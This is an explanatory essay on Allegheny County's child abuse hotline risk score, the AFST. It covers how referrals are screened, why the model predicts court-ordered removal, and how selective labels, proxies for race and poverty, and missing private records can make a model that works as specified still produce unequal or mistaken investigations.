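# Child welfare risk scoring and harm that arises without a misaligned component

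## How child abuse reports are screened and what the risk score does

Child protection agencies in the United States run hotlines that teachers, doctors, police officers, relatives and neighbours call to report suspected child abuse and neglect. Each report is called a referral. The agency either screens it in, which means sending it for investigation, or screens it out, which means closing it without one. Agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 federal fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them, according to the federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*.

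Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, have used a statistical tool to help screen child abuse reports. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores these reports from 1 to 20. It is a predictive risk model, which uses administrative records to estimate the chance of a later event. In its online guide, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) calls the AFST the first tool of its kind in child welfare. Other counties and states have since built similar tools. Officials, researchers and civil liberties groups disagree about whether they do families and children more harm than good.

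### From the phone call to the courtroom

State law determines whether hotline staff can choose not to send a referral for investigation. Pennsylvania sorts referrals under two statutes, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals allege that a child is at risk of harm for a wider and vaguer range of reasons, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county must investigate every CPS referral because the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, and a finding of abuse can put the perpetrator's name on ChildLine, the state registry. A GPS referral cannot lead to the registry, and the law lets the county decide whether to investigate it.

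The score therefore matters only for GPS referrals, which made up about 82% of all referrals after the tool arrived. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan noted in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) that the software also produces a score for CPS referrals, but it plays no part in the decision. "Abuse" and "neglect" are convenient but inexact names for the two categories, since about 9% of GPS referrals in the same study included an allegation of physical maltreatment. The most common GPS allegations were inadequate physical care (29%) and substance abuse by a caregiver (22%).

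In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls the hotline to say that two brothers, aged five and nine, come to school dirty and hungry, and that their mother has seemed drunk when she picks them up. Nobody alleges that she hits them, so the referral falls under General Protective Services (GPS).

The call goes to a screener, the hotline worker who recommends whether to screen a referral in. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the screener takes down the allegation, checks it with the teacher and against official data, and adds anyone else who lives in the house, then looks up all these people in the Data Warehouse, a county database that links records from many public services. After that, the screener runs the AFST. The model calculates a score for each child in the household, but the screen shows only the highest. If the younger brother scores 12 and the older one 16, the screener sees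 16. A typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), and the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

Sometimes a worker visits the family before anyone decides whether to investigate, which the county calls a field screen. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes the rules that took effect with the tool, which called for a visit when, for example, the allegations affected a child aged three or younger, or a family reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation. Staff could also request a visit whenever they wanted more information. Neither of these two rules applies to the brothers, because they are older than three and this is their family's first referral.

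The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor approves or changes it. For the highest scores, the high-risk protocol requires an investigation unless the supervisor overrides it. A score of 16 is below that range, so the screener and supervisor can decide either way. Suppose they screen the referral in.

An investigator, usually from one of the county's regional offices, now visits the home, interviews everyone in it, including the children, and talks to people such as teachers and doctors. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. It should establish whether maltreatment occurred, whether the children are safe and whether the family needs services, according to Allegheny County DHS's *A Parent's Handbook* (2022). The agency may then close the matter or open a case, which can involve monitoring by a social worker, parenting classes, counselling or drug treatment. Parents can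 refuse services, though the handbook warns that they bear the consequences.

The most serious outcome is removal, the court-ordered placement of a child in foster care. According to the Office of Children and Families in the Courts' *For Parents and Families*, a case comes to court when the agency files a petition alleging that a child lacks proper parental care and control. The court orders removal when it finds imminent and unresolved safety concerns. A first hearing must take place within 72 hours of the child leaving home, and according to Allegheny County DHS's *Report child abuse & neglect*, further reviews take place every three months. If the child has lived away from home under court supervision for 12 months, the court can release the agency from its duty to work towards the child's return. Some cases end with the termination of parental rights and adoption.

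Few referrals lead to services or a child's removal. In 2019 Allegheny County logged 17,734 calls, screened out 45% and assigned 44% for full investigation (Allegheny County, 2020). Most of the others concerned families with active cases. The county accepted about one in five of the investigated referrals for services. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 General Protective Services (GPS) referrals from 2010 to September 2019. The county had investigated 44% of them, and a court had removed at least one child within three months in about 9% of the investigated referrals. More families are screened out than investigated, and screening is the only stage at which anyone sees the score.

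### Who built the AFST and how it changed

Screeners could look up county records long before 2016, but the county had no way to check that they did, or that they weighed the same fact equally from one call to the next. A father's recent arrest might prompt an investigation of one family and go unnoticed in another family's referral. When researchers later applied the model to old referrals, they found that screeners had sent 48% of the lowest-scoring cases for investigation and had closed a quarter of the highest-scoring ones.

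That comparison uses the model's own scores, so by itself it shows only that the screeners' decisions differed from those scores. The children's outcomes give the model some support. Of the children the county investigated, half of the highest-scoring entered foster care within two years, compared with 1% of the lowest-scoring.

The county asked for proposals in 2014 and received 15. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. Before launch, Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tim Dare of the University of Auckland reviewed the plan and found it ethically acceptable. The county calls their review independent, although both had belonged to the consortium that won the contract. Design, software and two outside evaluations cost $1,185,424 in all.

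The first version drew on 21 sources of records, including earlier contact with child protection, county jail bookings, juvenile probation, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Race is not a predictor, though some of the predictors correlate with it. The tool gives no score when the county has only demographic details about a household, such as age and address. This happened for about one in ten referrals in April 2017.

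The score on the screen is a rank. Developers sorted past cases by their predicted probability and cut the list into 20 equal parts, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. A score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), a methods report, describes how the tool's second version differed from the first. Version 1 ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and used two models. One estimated the chance of removal within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if it did not. The screener saw the higher score.

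Version 2 replaced Version 1 at the end of 2018. It kept only one prediction target (the recorded event that a model learns to predict), which was the child's removal from home. The developers added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. They took out public benefits data and most of the mental health and drug treatment data because the definitions used in those records had changed over time. They also switched from ordinary logistic regression to LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and it kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. They added new high-risk and low-risk notices to the screen.

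Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the county revised the model again within weeks, in January 2019, after the available data changed. They count Version 3 as in use from July 2019.

Only screeners and their supervisors see the score. In 2019 the county considered showing it to managers later in the process, to help them set response times or check the handling of high-risk cases, but its 2024 paper states that investigators and caseworkers never see it. The courts had no access in 2019 either, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported that families and their lawyers cannot learn the score. Withholding it from investigators is useful because a worker who knows that a family scored 20 may be biased toward finding high risk. The score can still affect what happens later, since an investigator visits a GPS family only if a screener and a supervisor sent the referral on, and the score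 may have tipped their decision.

Douglas County, Colorado, has a tool closely related to the AFST. Vaithianathan's research centre built a prototype there in 2017 from child welfare and public benefits data, and the county began using the tool in February 2019 in a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Larimer and Arapahoe counties, also in Colorado, and Los Angeles County in California have introduced similar aids. Oregon's Department of Human Services modelled its Safety at Screening tool on the AFST. Illinois had dropped its tool, according to Ho and Burke's (2022) investigation for the Associated Press, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The Associated Press also cited an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count that found agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered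 algorithmic tools and at least 11 had deployed them.

### Four kinds of harm

Even a good model will make some errors. A model is calibrated when the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A false positive is a case flagged as high risk in which the predicted event does not happen, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which it does.

If a calibrated model gives each of 100 children a 50% chance of removal after an investigation, about 50 of them will stay at home. Those 50 are false positives if the county treats all 100 as high risk. If the model gives each of another 1,000 children a 1% chance, an investigation would have ended in foster care for about ten of them, and a county that closes all 1,000 referrals misses those ten. Both kinds of error occur even though the model's probabilities are right. The 50% and 1% figures are the removal rates that the developers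 found at the high and low ends of their scale.

The first kind of harm is a needless investigation or removal. Even in a courteous investigation, a stranger questions the children and asks their teachers and doctors about the parents. A needless removal is far more harmful. "Needless" refers to the actual danger to the child, which no database records, so it does not correspond exactly to "false positive". If the investigator in the two brothers' case finds no food in the kitchen and arranges help, the visit was worthwhile, but a count that treats only removals as true positives will list it as a false positive. A removal also does not prove that the child needed to be removed.

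A child in danger suffers the second kind of harm when the agency misses them. When the county set the Version 1 score threshold for an investigation, it aimed to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. With the same model, a lower threshold would catch more of these children but also send investigators to more homes where nothing is wrong.

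Third, investigations and removals can fall on one group of families more often than differences in danger to their children would justify. Black residents make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of all referrals involve a Black child. ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* applied the tool's method to data from 2010 to 2014. Because the screen shows only the highest score in a household, about 33% of Black households would have carried the high-risk label, compared with 20% of non-Black households. This simulation used referrals that predate the tool, and it does not show how much of the gap reflects real differences in danger. Before 2016, when screeners worked without a score, the county was already 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved a White child.

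The fourth kind is a decision that a family cannot contest. The parents' handbook lists three things that parents may appeal: the decision to accept them for services, the family plan that sets out what they must do, and a ChildLine finding of abuse, which cannot result from a GPS investigation. The list includes neither the decision to investigate nor the score, and parents who do not know the score can hardly point out that it is based on someone else's jail record or an outdated entry. Parents can call a complaints line, and if a child is removed, the case goes before a judge and they have the right to a lawyer, but these protections apply after the screening decision has taken effect.

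### Harm without a failed component

Some harm in such a system occurs because a component or procedure failed. During the AFST's first year, a technical fault caused some screens to show wrong scores. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and some referrals they had set aside as minor turned out a week or two later to have high scores. The remedy in such cases is to repair the fault or restore the procedure.

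Other harm may have no such cause. A component *behaves as specified* when it does the job its designers gave it, with the stated accuracy and no hidden aim. The components here include the model, the display, the default rules and the staff, whose specification is the county's procedure. The stated accuracy can be far from perfect. Given a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home and a randomly chosen child who stayed, Version 2 gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time. A model with that accuracy still behaves as specified when it ranks a pair in the wrong order.

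Whether the four harms can arise when every component behaves as specified matters for *model-level alignment*, the common strategy of making AI safe by ensuring that each model pursues what its developers or users intend. The AFST is a weighted sum of entries in public records, so it has no aims, hidden or otherwise. If families or children are harmed while it predicts exactly what its developers built it to predict, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the choice of what to predict or in how the county uses the prediction.

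Whether the tools cause net harm is disputed. Allegheny County DHS concludes that the AFST has improved screening decisions and narrowed racial gaps. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, find that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and White children. They also cite a randomised trial in which giving staff access to a similar score reduced hospital stays for child injuries.

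Researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, and most of the reactions to child welfare risk models were negative. Allegheny County considers many of the concerns unfounded. In 2023, the Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* that federal officials were examining the AFST over possible discrimination against families with disabilities.

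The risk score could have a net benefit and still leave some people worse off. A county could make fewer wrong decisions each year than it did before 2016, but still investigate some families needlessly or miss some children because the score changed a decision that a screener alone would have got right.

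## What the score predicts and which records it uses

The two brothers in the hypothetical referral received a score of 16, which ranks the estimated chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The score does not estimate the chance that the boy will come to harm, or that the teacher is right about the mother's drinking. Removal and harm often occur together, but not always, so a model can predict removal very well and still lead the county to investigate the wrong homes.

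### Why the developers settled on removal

A screener wants to know whether a child will come to harm if nobody steps in. In the tool's original methodology report, which Allegheny County DHS published in 2017, the developers call this latent risk. To model it directly, they would need past referrals after which nobody investigated, offered services or removed a child, and two years of data on how those children fared. A child protection agency has nothing close to this, because it investigates about half of the children named in referrals, and what happens to them afterwards depends partly on what the agency did. Hospitals can get close when they predict readmissions, because they can study patients who received no care after discharge.

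The developers therefore looked for a recorded event that could stand in for harm. Confirmed findings of maltreatment were unsuitable because they have no very meaningful definition for GPS referrals. Deaths and near-deaths are objective but far too rare to train a model on. Among children reported between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 died or suffered critical injuries from maltreatment more than 50 days after the call, and the county had screened out ten of them.

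Version 1 predicted two events that appear often in county records: removal from home and re-referral, meaning a new report after the county had screened out an earlier one. The developers took removal as a sign that child protection workers had serious fears for a child's safety. They chose re-referral because the county could spare a family an investigation if nobody was likely to report the child again. About 13% of the children whom the county screened in between March 2010 and April 2014 entered foster care within two years, and 53% of those it screened out were reported again within two years.

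Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the re-referral model in Version 2. A high score could reflect repeated hotline calls about the same complaint in a custody dispute. Black children are more overrepresented among referrals than at any later stage, so a model of future referrals tended to overrepresent them too. Screeners did not think the calls with high re-referral scores warranted investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital records, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores.

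These are good reasons, but the change had a drawback. Teachers, neighbours and relatives, not the agency, decide whether to make a new report. Allegheny County DHS made this point in its list of frequently asked questions, when it defended Version 1 against the charge that the tool merely predicts what the child welfare system will do. The same defence does not work for Version 2, because the only event it predicts is one that the agency helps to bring about.

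### Equal danger, unequal scores

A judge can order a removal only after an investigator has decided what to look for and what to write down, and the agency has decided to file a petition. A removal therefore reflects both the danger to the child and how the agency and the court respond to families like the child's. If they respond differently to two groups of families, the predictions will also differ, even where the danger is the same.

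In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 children, and 10% of the children in each group suffer serious harm. After an investigation, the court removes 60% of the harmed children in group A and 40% of those in group B. It also removes 6% of the children in group A who have not suffered serious harm, and 2% of such children in group B.

| Per 1,000 children | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
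| Children who suffer serious harm | 100 | 100 |
| Removals of harmed children | 60 | 40 |
| Removals of unharmed children | 54 | 18 |
| All removals | 114 | 58 |
| Harmed children who stay at home | 40 | 60 |

If *h* is the share of children who suffer harm, *r* the removal rate for harmed children and *u* the removal rate for unharmed children, the overall removal rate is *hr* + (1 − *h*)*u*. For group A that is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.06, or 11.4%. For group B it is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 5.8%. A perfectly calibrated model whose only input is a child's group will predict these figures.

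The model therefore rates children in group A as about twice as risky as children in group B, although they are in no more danger. The harm rate in group B would have to rise from 10% to about 25% for the two groups to get the same prediction. If a county investigated every family with a predicted risk above 10%, it would investigate all families in group A and none in group B.

The usual checks on a model would not catch this. An analyst who tests calibration will find that 11.4% of group A entered foster care, as predicted. More data would only make the estimates of 11.4% and 5.8% more precise, and a better algorithm would produce the same two numbers. The model behaves as specified, and the problem comes from choosing to predict removal when people remove children unevenly.

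Nobody can fill in the real figures for Allegheny County, because no database records which children were actually in danger. Groups A and B might be poor and well-off families, Black and White families, or families served by two regional offices with different practices. A court might be right to remove more of the harmed children in group A if they were in graver danger or had no relatives to stay with. The example assumes there are no such differences, so it shows how a distortion could arise, but not whether one has.

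In their report on Version 2, the developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, acknowledge "valid concerns" that the model may predict the system's response rather than the true underlying risk. They and the county have offered two answers, one about judges and one about hospitals.

Allegheny County DHS argues in its list of frequently asked questions that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency, because a judge makes the decision and the parents, the children and the county all have attorneys. This argument has some force, since a judge who turns down weak petitions will reduce the number of unharmed children in foster care, which in the example means lowering the 6% and the 2%. But a judge rules only on the petitions that the agency files, and can't help a harmed child in group B whose case never reaches the court. If the agency files more readily against one kind of family, a fair-minded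 court will narrow the difference but may not eliminate it.

### "Experiencing harm"

The county's public descriptions of the score have not always distinguished removal from harm. In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) described the tool on its analytics site as predicting whether a child "will later experience a foster care placement". On an earlier version of the tool's web page, the county said that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement". An April 2024 research summary by DHS describes the score as estimating the probability of safety issues so significant that a judge will order the child's removal, which treats the order as proof of the issues. The description in the county's current online guide does not mention a judge, and presents the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

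According to the 2024 summary, removal is still the only target, so the guide describes what the county cares about rather than what the model estimates. A resident who reads the guide would conclude that the children in group A are in twice as much danger as those in group B. The guide also omits the condition that the county investigates, so a score looks like a forecast of what will happen to a child if the county does nothing. The developers said they could not measure that latent risk.

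This kind of shorthand would be harmless if high scores coincided closely enough with harm, and the answer about hospitals is meant to show that they do.

### The comparison with hospital records

Hospital records can be used to check the score from outside the child welfare system, because doctors and nurses write them, not caseworkers. Most children in Allegheny County use the same hospital, UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, so its records cover families at all income levels, unlike those of a programme for people on low incomes.

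The main study is *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020). It covers 47,305 children referred to the county between April 2010 and May 2016. The researchers calculated the score each child would have received and linked the referrals to emergency visits and hospital admissions between 2002 and 2015. The linkage was probabilistic, meaning that they paired records that very probably belonged to the same child. All the referrals came in before the tool's launch, so the scores could not have influenced what the county did.

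The study compared children in the top 5% of scores with children in the bottom half.

| Hospital encounters per 1,000 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury associated with abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

High-scoring children had about three times the rate of injuries and ten times the rate of injuries associated with abuse. The researchers also used cancer as a placebo test. Bad parenting does not cause childhood cancer, so a link between high scores and cancer would probably have meant that high-scoring families are sicker or use the hospital more. They found no association between the scores and cancer.

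An earlier comparison by the developers, in the 2017 methodology report that Allegheny County DHS published, supports the same conclusion. Hospital visits after a physical assault were 17 times as common among children with a score of 20 as among children with a score of 1 (3.14% against 0.18%), while visits after an accidental fall were only 1.4 times as common. This difference would be hard to explain if the score measured only the agency's habits. In their report on Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues also found that each extra point on the scale was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths from maltreatment per 1,000 children.

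This is good evidence that a child with a high removal score is, on average, in more danger than a child with a low one. But about 998 in 1,000 of the highest-scoring children had no hospital encounter for abuse, so the score poorly predicts which particular child will be injured. Hospital records also capture injuries far better than hunger, filth or missed school, and that kind of neglect makes up most of what screeners decide about.

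Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, that the agency would probably have intervened in the families it judged to be at high risk, and that its actions could confound the link between scores and later injuries. The direction of the error is hard to guess. Services or foster care may have prevented some injuries, in which case the true link is stronger than the study found. But children monitored by the agency may also see doctors more often, and a doctor who knows about the agency's involvement may be quicker to record an injury as abuse, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

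Timing is also a problem, though the developers have partly addressed it. An injury can itself lead to a referral, and the 2017 comparison counted injuries from both before and after the call. For Version 2, the developers ran the comparison in four ways, two of which counted only injuries that followed the score, and found a positive correlation in all four.

However, the hospital comparison does not test for the distortion in the two-group example. There, harmed children are ten times as likely as unharmed children to enter foster care in group A, and 20 times as likely in group B. A researcher who pooled the groups and checked removals against hospital records would find a strong correlation and might conclude that the target is sound. Group A's predictions would still be twice as high as group B's for children in the same danger. To detect that, the researcher would have to compare how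 often children with the same score come to harm in each group.

The developers have published a similar analysis for race. In the report on Version 2, they divide the odds of a later hospital encounter among children on high-risk referrals by the odds among all other children. A ratio of 1 would mean that the high-risk label does not help predict these encounters.

| Odds ratio, high-risk against all others | Black children | Non-Black children |
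|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury associated with abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

A high-risk label thus predicts later injury less well for Black children. This may be because the agency and the courts have removed Black children at lower levels of danger, as with group A. Odds ratios cannot establish this, because they compare children within each group and do not give the injury rates of Black and non-Black children at the same score. Differences in how families use the hospital could also explain the pattern.

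The cancer placebo test fails for non-Black children, whose odds ratio of 1.68 is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). Some of the stronger link between their scores and their injuries may therefore have nothing to do with maltreatment. Across all children, the cancer odds ratio is 1.23 and not significant, which is the result the developers emphasise.

### Whose lives the county has on record

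A model can use only recorded information. The county has been building its Data Warehouse since 1998, and by 2017 it held records on about one million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). That total accumulated over nearly two decades and must include many people who have since died or moved away, so it doesn't mean the warehouse covers nearly all of the county's 1.2 million residents. The records also come from public bodies, including the largest school districts.

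Most of the predictors in Version 2 describe a family's past dealings with public agencies. They include the number of earlier referrals about the child, the months a parent spent in the county jail during the past one or three years, time on juvenile probation, and how recently anyone on the referral used a behavioural health service. An earlier referral can raise the score even if investigators found nothing wrong, though the county must erase an unfounded report after one year and 120 days. A few predictors have no obvious connection to danger, such as whether the call came in the morning. The developers chose variables that improved prediction, and warned in 2017 that even researchers could not interpret the weights as causal effects.

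The developers dropped the public benefits data from Version 2, but the model still includes signs of poverty. The birth records they added include the mother's education, whether she was married, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood is also a predictor.

The score also depends on how the model handles missing records. In Version 2, a variable is set to zero if the data behind it are missing. The developers often added a second variable to flag missing data, but no database can flag treatment that the county never heard about. Suppose the mother of the two brothers has sought help for her drinking. The Data Warehouse includes her visits if she went to a publicly funded clinic, but not if she went to a private one through her employer's insurance. In the second case, her entry looks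 the same as that of a mother who has never had a drink.

Under Version 1, some referrals received no score because records were lacking. Screeners sent 23% of these for investigation, compared with 31% of referrals with low scores and 41% of all referrals, according to Allegheny County DHS. The families without scores may have given less cause for worry, so the figures do not show that the lack of a score protected them.

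### Eubanks and the county's reply

Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case against building a risk score from such records in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. After *Wired* printed an excerpt that January, the county published a reply, and Eubanks (2018) answered it two weeks later.

Eubanks credits the county's staff with the best of intentions, but she argues that the AFST is unjust and discriminatory. In her account, it draws on data about families who use public services and has none about families who pay for help privately, so poor and working-class families get higher scores and more scrutiny. She quotes Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help to protect children.

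In its reply of 31 January 2018, the county objected that Eubanks had unfairly described the tool as targeting the poor. On its web page about the tool, it said her piece had "numerous inaccuracies". Its main evidence concerned public benefits. Allegheny County DHS later said that, for 45% of families, receiving benefits such as food stamps went with a lower score than similar families had without them.

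Eubanks argued that if benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, they must have raised it for the other 55%. That does not quite follow, because benefits may have made no difference for some of the 55%. But the county's figure does not refute her main point either, because it covers only benefit payments and she was writing about everything that families with money can buy without the county knowing. The figure also describes Version 1, and the current tool has no benefits data that could lower anyone's score.

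Eubanks had also asked for the weights of the variables, and reported that the county and its contractors had refused. Without the weights, an outsider cannot tell whether a given entry raises or lowers a score. In its 2019 report on Version 2, the county lists the variables and offers the weights on request. The county also rejected her statement that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation, because a supervisor can override it. Eubanks replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless someone stops it.

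An example helps show how far her central argument applies. Imagine 100 families who use public clinics and 100 who use private ones. In each group, ten families have a parent who has been treated for a serious addiction. After an investigation, a court would remove a child from 30% of those families and 4% of the rest, so the true removal rate is 6.6% in both groups.

The model has treatment records only for the ten addicted parents who went to public clinics, and it correctly predicts a 30% chance of removal for their families. Its records don't distinguish the other 190 families, so it predicts their average, about 5.4%, for each of them. The predictions are calibrated, since families in each group lose children to foster care at the predicted rate. But the average prediction is 7.8% for users of public clinics and 5.4% for users of private ones. If the county investigates every family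 with a predicted chance above 20%, it will visit ten families from public clinics and none from private clinics, although the private clinics have treated just as many addicted parents.

Eubanks's argument therefore holds in this simple case, even without bias in how the court treats the two groups. The children of the ten addicted parents at private clinics also lose out, because they are in as much danger as the other children but the county does not know about them.

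Adding an indicator of poverty to the predictors can correct part of the error. If the model also uses public insurance status, its prediction falls to 4% for the other 90 families at public clinics and rises to 6.6% for everyone at private clinics, which makes the average prediction equal for the two groups. But the model still cannot distinguish the addicted parents at private clinics from the other parents there, so the investigators visit the same ten homes as before.

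If the county used fewer records to avoid the problem, the tool would probably become less accurate. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity in identifying child abuse and neglect* tested a model that predicted maltreatment among children aged ten and under from their medical bills alone. The model identified 98.5% of the maltreated children but also flagged more than nine in ten of the others. Given one maltreated child and one who had not been maltreated, it ranked them correctly about 62% of the time. The equivalent figure for removals under Version 2 of the AFST is 76%. The comparison is rough because the two models predict different events in different populations, but it suggests that much of the tool's accuracy comes from the breadth of the Data Warehouse, which is what Eubanks objects to.

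Other critics think that no amount of administrative data would be enough. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) studied caseworkers' notes from an agency in the Midwest. They found that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk, for instance by watching parents very closely and giving them little say in decisions. Databases of client characteristics do not record these risks. The notes also showed that a family's situation could improve and worsen several times during a case, so a score from a single moment could not describe it fully.

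It is less clear whether richer records would improve predictions. When Moon and colleagues used scores from a standard parenting questionnaire to predict whether children would return to their parents, the best model was right in 86.4% of cases but identified only 16.7% of those in which the children did not return. A model based on the topics of caseworkers' notes identified 35.7%, still fewer than the half that a coin toss would be expected to identify. The study covered 277 families at a late stage of their cases, so it is weak evidence about a hotline tool trained on tens of thousands of referrals.

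### Race without a race variable

The developers tested Version 1 with and without race as a predictor. The removal model ranked a randomly chosen pair of children correctly about 77% of the time with race and 76% without it. Either way, the group with the highest scores contained 49% of the children who died or nearly died from maltreatment. The county left race out because including it improved the predictions so little.

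Leaving race out of the model reduced the racial disparity in scores but did not eliminate it. With race included, Black children made up 56% of the highest-risk group and 15% of the lowest-risk group, a ratio of 3.76. Without race, the shares were 51% and 19%, a ratio of 2.66. In the 2017 report that Allegheny County DHS published, the developers wrote that race remains a factor in the scores because other predictors, such as criminal justice history, are highly correlated with it, possibly as a result of institutional racial bias.

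Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and the developers delete the variable that records which group a child belongs to. They keep a variable for whether a parent has been in jail, which is true of 80% of the families in group A and 20% of those in group B. Suppose also that, within each group, a parent's jail record is unrelated to harm or removal. Most families with a jail record belong to group A, so their removal rate is 10.3%, while the rate for families without one is 6.9%. The model learns these two rates, so its average prediction is 9.6% for group A and 7.6% for group B.

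Deleting the variable shrinks the gap between the groups from 5.6 percentage points to 2.0. A dozen more variables of the same sort, such as neighbourhood poverty or a mother's education, could together separate the groups almost as well as the deleted variable did, and most of the gap would return. Nobody has to intend this, because any method that looks for patterns in past removals will give weight to whatever helps distinguish children whom courts removed from those they did not.

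The developers could remove the jail records too. In the example, the model would lose no information about danger, because the jail records indicate only group membership. In real families, a parent's repeated jail terms may also be a sign of trouble at home, and a model without them would miss some children in danger. If the only recorded outcome is one that institutions produced, statistical analysis cannot determine how much of a predictor's weight reflects danger and how much reflects the way those institutions treat a group.

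Allegheny County DHS reports that 47% of Black children and 39% of White children received a score of 15 or more up to the end of 2017. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues report slight differences in accuracy which suggest that the scores of non-Black children are a little too high compared with those of Black children. This comparison checks the scores against removals, and by that measure the tool does not exaggerate the risk to Black children. But if courts and caseworkers have removed Black children more readily than White children in equal danger, a model could pass this test and still overstate the danger to Black children. The weaker link between Black children's scores and their later injuries is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

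## Missing outcomes and feedback from past investigations

If the supervisor had closed the referral about the two brothers, nobody would have visited them, and the county would never have found out what was in the kitchen or whether a judge would have ordered their removal. Removals may be an uneven measure of danger, but the county does not have even that measure for a closed referral.

A label is the recorded outcome from which a model learns. Labels are selective when someone's earlier decision determines which cases have one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of a judge who denies bail and so never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Hotline screening leaves similar gaps in the recorded outcomes.

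| What the county would like to know | Child screened in | Child screened out |
|---|---|---|
| What conditions in the home are like | An investigator sees and records them | Unknown, unless a worker made a field screen |
| Whether an investigation leads to removal | Known | Unknown |
| Whether anyone reports the child again | Known, but the investigation may have affected it | Known |
| How the child fares without an investigation | Unknown | Partly known, from later reports, hospital visits and deaths |

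A screened-out child can still enter foster care after a later report. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore count a closed referral as a false negative if a court removes the child within six months. This method cannot detect a mistake if nobody reports the child again.

A referral closed without investigation is weak evidence that a child is safe. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) calculated from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those children may have been safe at the time of that report, but an agency that treated every closed referral as a correct decision would be wrong about many of them.

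### Training and testing on investigated children

To build Version 2 of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records, one for each child on each referral between April 2010 and July 2014. They excluded the 36,410 in which the county had screened the child out, trained the model on 32,224 of the remaining 45,801, and tested it on the other 13,577. The model's 76% accuracy at ranking pairs of children was therefore measured only on children who had been screened in for investigation, whereas screeners run the tool before anyone has decided whether to investigate.

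In the notation of De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome *Y* for a child with records *X*. The data give P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance for a child with those records whom someone chose to investigate (*D* = 1). The two are equal only if the decision to investigate carries no information about the outcome beyond what is in the records.

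Screeners do have such information, because they talk to the caller. Suppose 200 children have identical records. For 100 of them, the caller describes something alarming that no variable captures. The screeners send all 100 for investigation, and a court removes 40. The callers who report the other 100 sound doubtful, so the screeners close those referrals, although investigations would have led to five removals. The model learns a removal rate of 40% for children with these records, but the rate would be 22.5% if all 200 were investigated. A test on other investigated children will confirm the 40%, because screeners selected those children in the same way.

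Version 2 uses the type of allegation as a predictor, which should narrow this kind of gap but cannot close it. "Caregiver substance abuse" covers both a report from a teacher who smelled alcohol once and a report from a teacher who has watched a mother fall over.

Children whom screeners almost never investigate pose another difficulty. Analysts often correct a skewed sample by weighting. If the county investigates one in ten referrals of some type, each one it investigates can count ten times. Weighting can't help when the county investigates none of them, so the model has to extrapolate from children with other types of referrals.

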